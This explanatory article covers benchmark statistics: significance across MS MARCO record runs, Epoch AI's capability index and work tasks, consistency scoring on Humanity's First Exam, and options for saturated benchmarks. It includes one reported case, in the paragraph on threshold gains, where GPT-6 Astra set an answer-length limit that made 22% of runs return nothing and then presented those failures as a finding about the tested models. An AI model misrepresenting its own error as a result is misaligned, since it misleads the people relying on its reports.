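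### Ten records on one leaderboard

Small gains did add up on the MS MARCO leaderboard for ranking documents, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. Lin, Campos and colleagues (2021), in *Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?*, analysed the ten runs that successively held the record between August 2020 and February 2021. Each system searched 3.2 million web pages to answer 5,793 hidden test queries, each with exactly one page labelled relevant. A system scored 1 for a query if that page came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and 0 if the page was not in the top 100. The official score is the average over all queries.

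The table shows some of the comparisons, with p-values from a t-test. A Bonferroni correction for all ten comparisons in the study would require a p-value below 0.005.

| Runs compared | Gap (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd record | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| 1st and 3rd | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| 1st and 4th | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| 1st and 5th | 2.4 | 0.0008 |
| 1st and 10th | 5.2 | below 0.0001 |
| 9th and 10th | 1.1 | 0.15 |

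The fifth record was the first to be clearly better than the original one, and the tenth was not significantly better than the ninth. But scores rose by more than five points in half a year, a gain that anyone who dismissed each new record as noise would have missed. Luck probably inflated the latest record a little, but it can't explain a gap that large. The small gains could add up because every new run had to beat the best existing score on the same hidden queries, which ruled out weak baselines.

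Lin and colleagues were surprised that they could not confirm smaller gains with more than 5,000 queries. They argue that this is because the official score combines two different abilities, finding the relevant page and placing it near the top. The top run (the tenth) found the page for 17% of queries where the runner-up (the ninth) did not, and the reverse happened for 12%. When both found it, the runner-up placed it higher, at an average position of 5.2 compared with 5.8. The top run is therefore better for someone willing to read through 100 results, but the runner-up may be better for someone who looks only at the first few.

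Low statistical power also seems to be part of the explanation, although Lin and colleagues reject it. The ninth run missed the page for about 20% of queries and the tenth for about 15%. They missed it together for only 3%, as expected if their misses were independent, so a paired test had little advantage over an unpaired one. The p-values imply a standard error of about 0.75 points for the gap, so a lead must be nearly 1.5 points to be significant even without a correction.

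Lin and colleagues suggest calling a run better only if it significantly improves one of the two abilities without significantly harming the other. The tenth run fails this test by uncorrected p-values, because it ranked pages significantly lower than the ninth did. The rule works here because each query has a single relevant page; with several, the two abilities would be harder to separate.

### What a tie can hide

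Two systems with the same average can also have different strengths. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports index scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics alone but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167.

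Epoch also tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standards it applies to staff. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described a round with six models and 11 tasks. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, with work that met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

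Their successors did not tie. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index in November, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The 17-point gap is large, but it is based on few tasks if the November round was about the same size as October's. If the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error around the average gap over 11 tasks is about 13 points, and a 17-point lead is significant. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin is about 20 points, and the lead could be due to chance.

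The value of a gain may depend on whether it crosses a threshold, and neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. A score of 65% does not mean that a model saves 65% of the work, since a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A gain of a few points that makes checking unnecessary could therefore matter much more than a rise from 65% to 82% that still leaves someone checking everything.

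The two models rank in the opposite order on another benchmark, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 models on 544 short questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four variants four times.

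| Model | Right on one try (%) | Right on all 16 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, although each scored between 95.6% and 97.8% on a single try. A single failure can sharply lower the stricter score. If a model answers three variants in a family correctly on all six tries and the fourth on five of six, it has 23 right answers out of 24. But the chance that four tries drawn from the fourth variant's six are all correct is only 5/15, so the family scores 0.33.

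The gaps are therefore bound to widen somewhat, but the stricter measure also separates some models more reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.0 point on one try, which is less than one standard error if we treat the two scores as independent. When all 16 tries must succeed, it leads by 9.0 points, or about 2.4 standard errors.

A model can score low on this measure even if its answers are consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% on all four, so its results hardly varied between tries. It nearly always failed the same 11 or so questions, which is enough to make it fail about 8% of the families. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from answers that changed between tries.

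Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use. People answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time, less often than the leading models did on one try. Nobody measured how often a person would get all 16 right.

The choice between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra therefore depends on the job. Fable 5.2 did better on Epoch's open-ended tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra did better on short questions, most of them with pictures, where consistency matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead overall on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks, but did badly at software engineering.

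### What to do with a flat benchmark

Once a benchmark stops separating the best systems, its community can enlarge it, make it harder, measure something else on the same items, or abandon it. Each choice makes new results harder to compare with old ones, some much more than others.

Adding items of the same kind does the least harm, because organisers can report scores on the old and new parts separately. They still have to rerun the older systems, which may no longer be available. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions but couldn't include it in their results, because Google had since redirected requests for it to a newer model. More items help only if the test is too small, and they can't restore a ranking when nearly every system gets nearly everything right.

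Repeated trials keep the old items and still provide the ordinary one-try score. Their main drawback is the extra computing, since six tries at 544 questions require 3,264 answers per model. Researchers also can't calculate consistency for an old system with only one published run. Graded credit, which rewards results better than a pass, has a similar limitation because earlier evaluations often did not save the measurements it needs.

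Harder test items spread out the top scores again, but the new scores are on a different scale from the old ones. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends giving up at least one of four convenient features: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and a level that human experts can still beat. For example, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models in which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%.

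Such tests usually take more time and money to build, and very hard ones can be uninformative because every model scores low. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored just 12% when the benchmark came out. That is about 25 of 206 tasks, with a margin of error of more than four points, and weaker models had even less room to differ.

Human graders can assess work that has no single right answer. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a professional's. The best rate was 2.5% when the index was released and has since reached 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But the newer models also had better supporting software, so the increase doesn't measure progress in the models alone.

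Unsolved problems have no human ceiling, and a program can check the answers to some of them, as in Epoch AI's collection of open mathematics problems. Comparing systems on these problems is difficult because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, each one is more of a case study than a test item. Also, after one system solves a problem and someone publishes the solution, later systems may have had access to it.

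Removing saturated tasks saves effort but changes the average score. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its work test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. If a model scores 100% on one task and averages 65% on 11 others, removing the solved task lowers its overall score from 68% to 65%, even though the model is no worse.

Keeping saturated items can distort results too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses 37 benchmarks to estimate how long a task, in human working time, a model can handle without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the usual curve no longer fitted well. To get a rough estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed the model would score zero on all of them, so the result depends partly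 on failures that nobody observed.

A combined index can connect old and new tests if enough systems have taken both. The Epoch index does this, according to the news site ProPakistani, but its scores also change. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's comparison and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's, presumably because Epoch updates its estimates as new results arrive.

Organisers can limit the break between old and new results by running the same systems on both benchmarks before they retire the old one. They can also keep the old test available for smaller models, or for new methods that may end a plateau, as language models did in word sense disambiguation.
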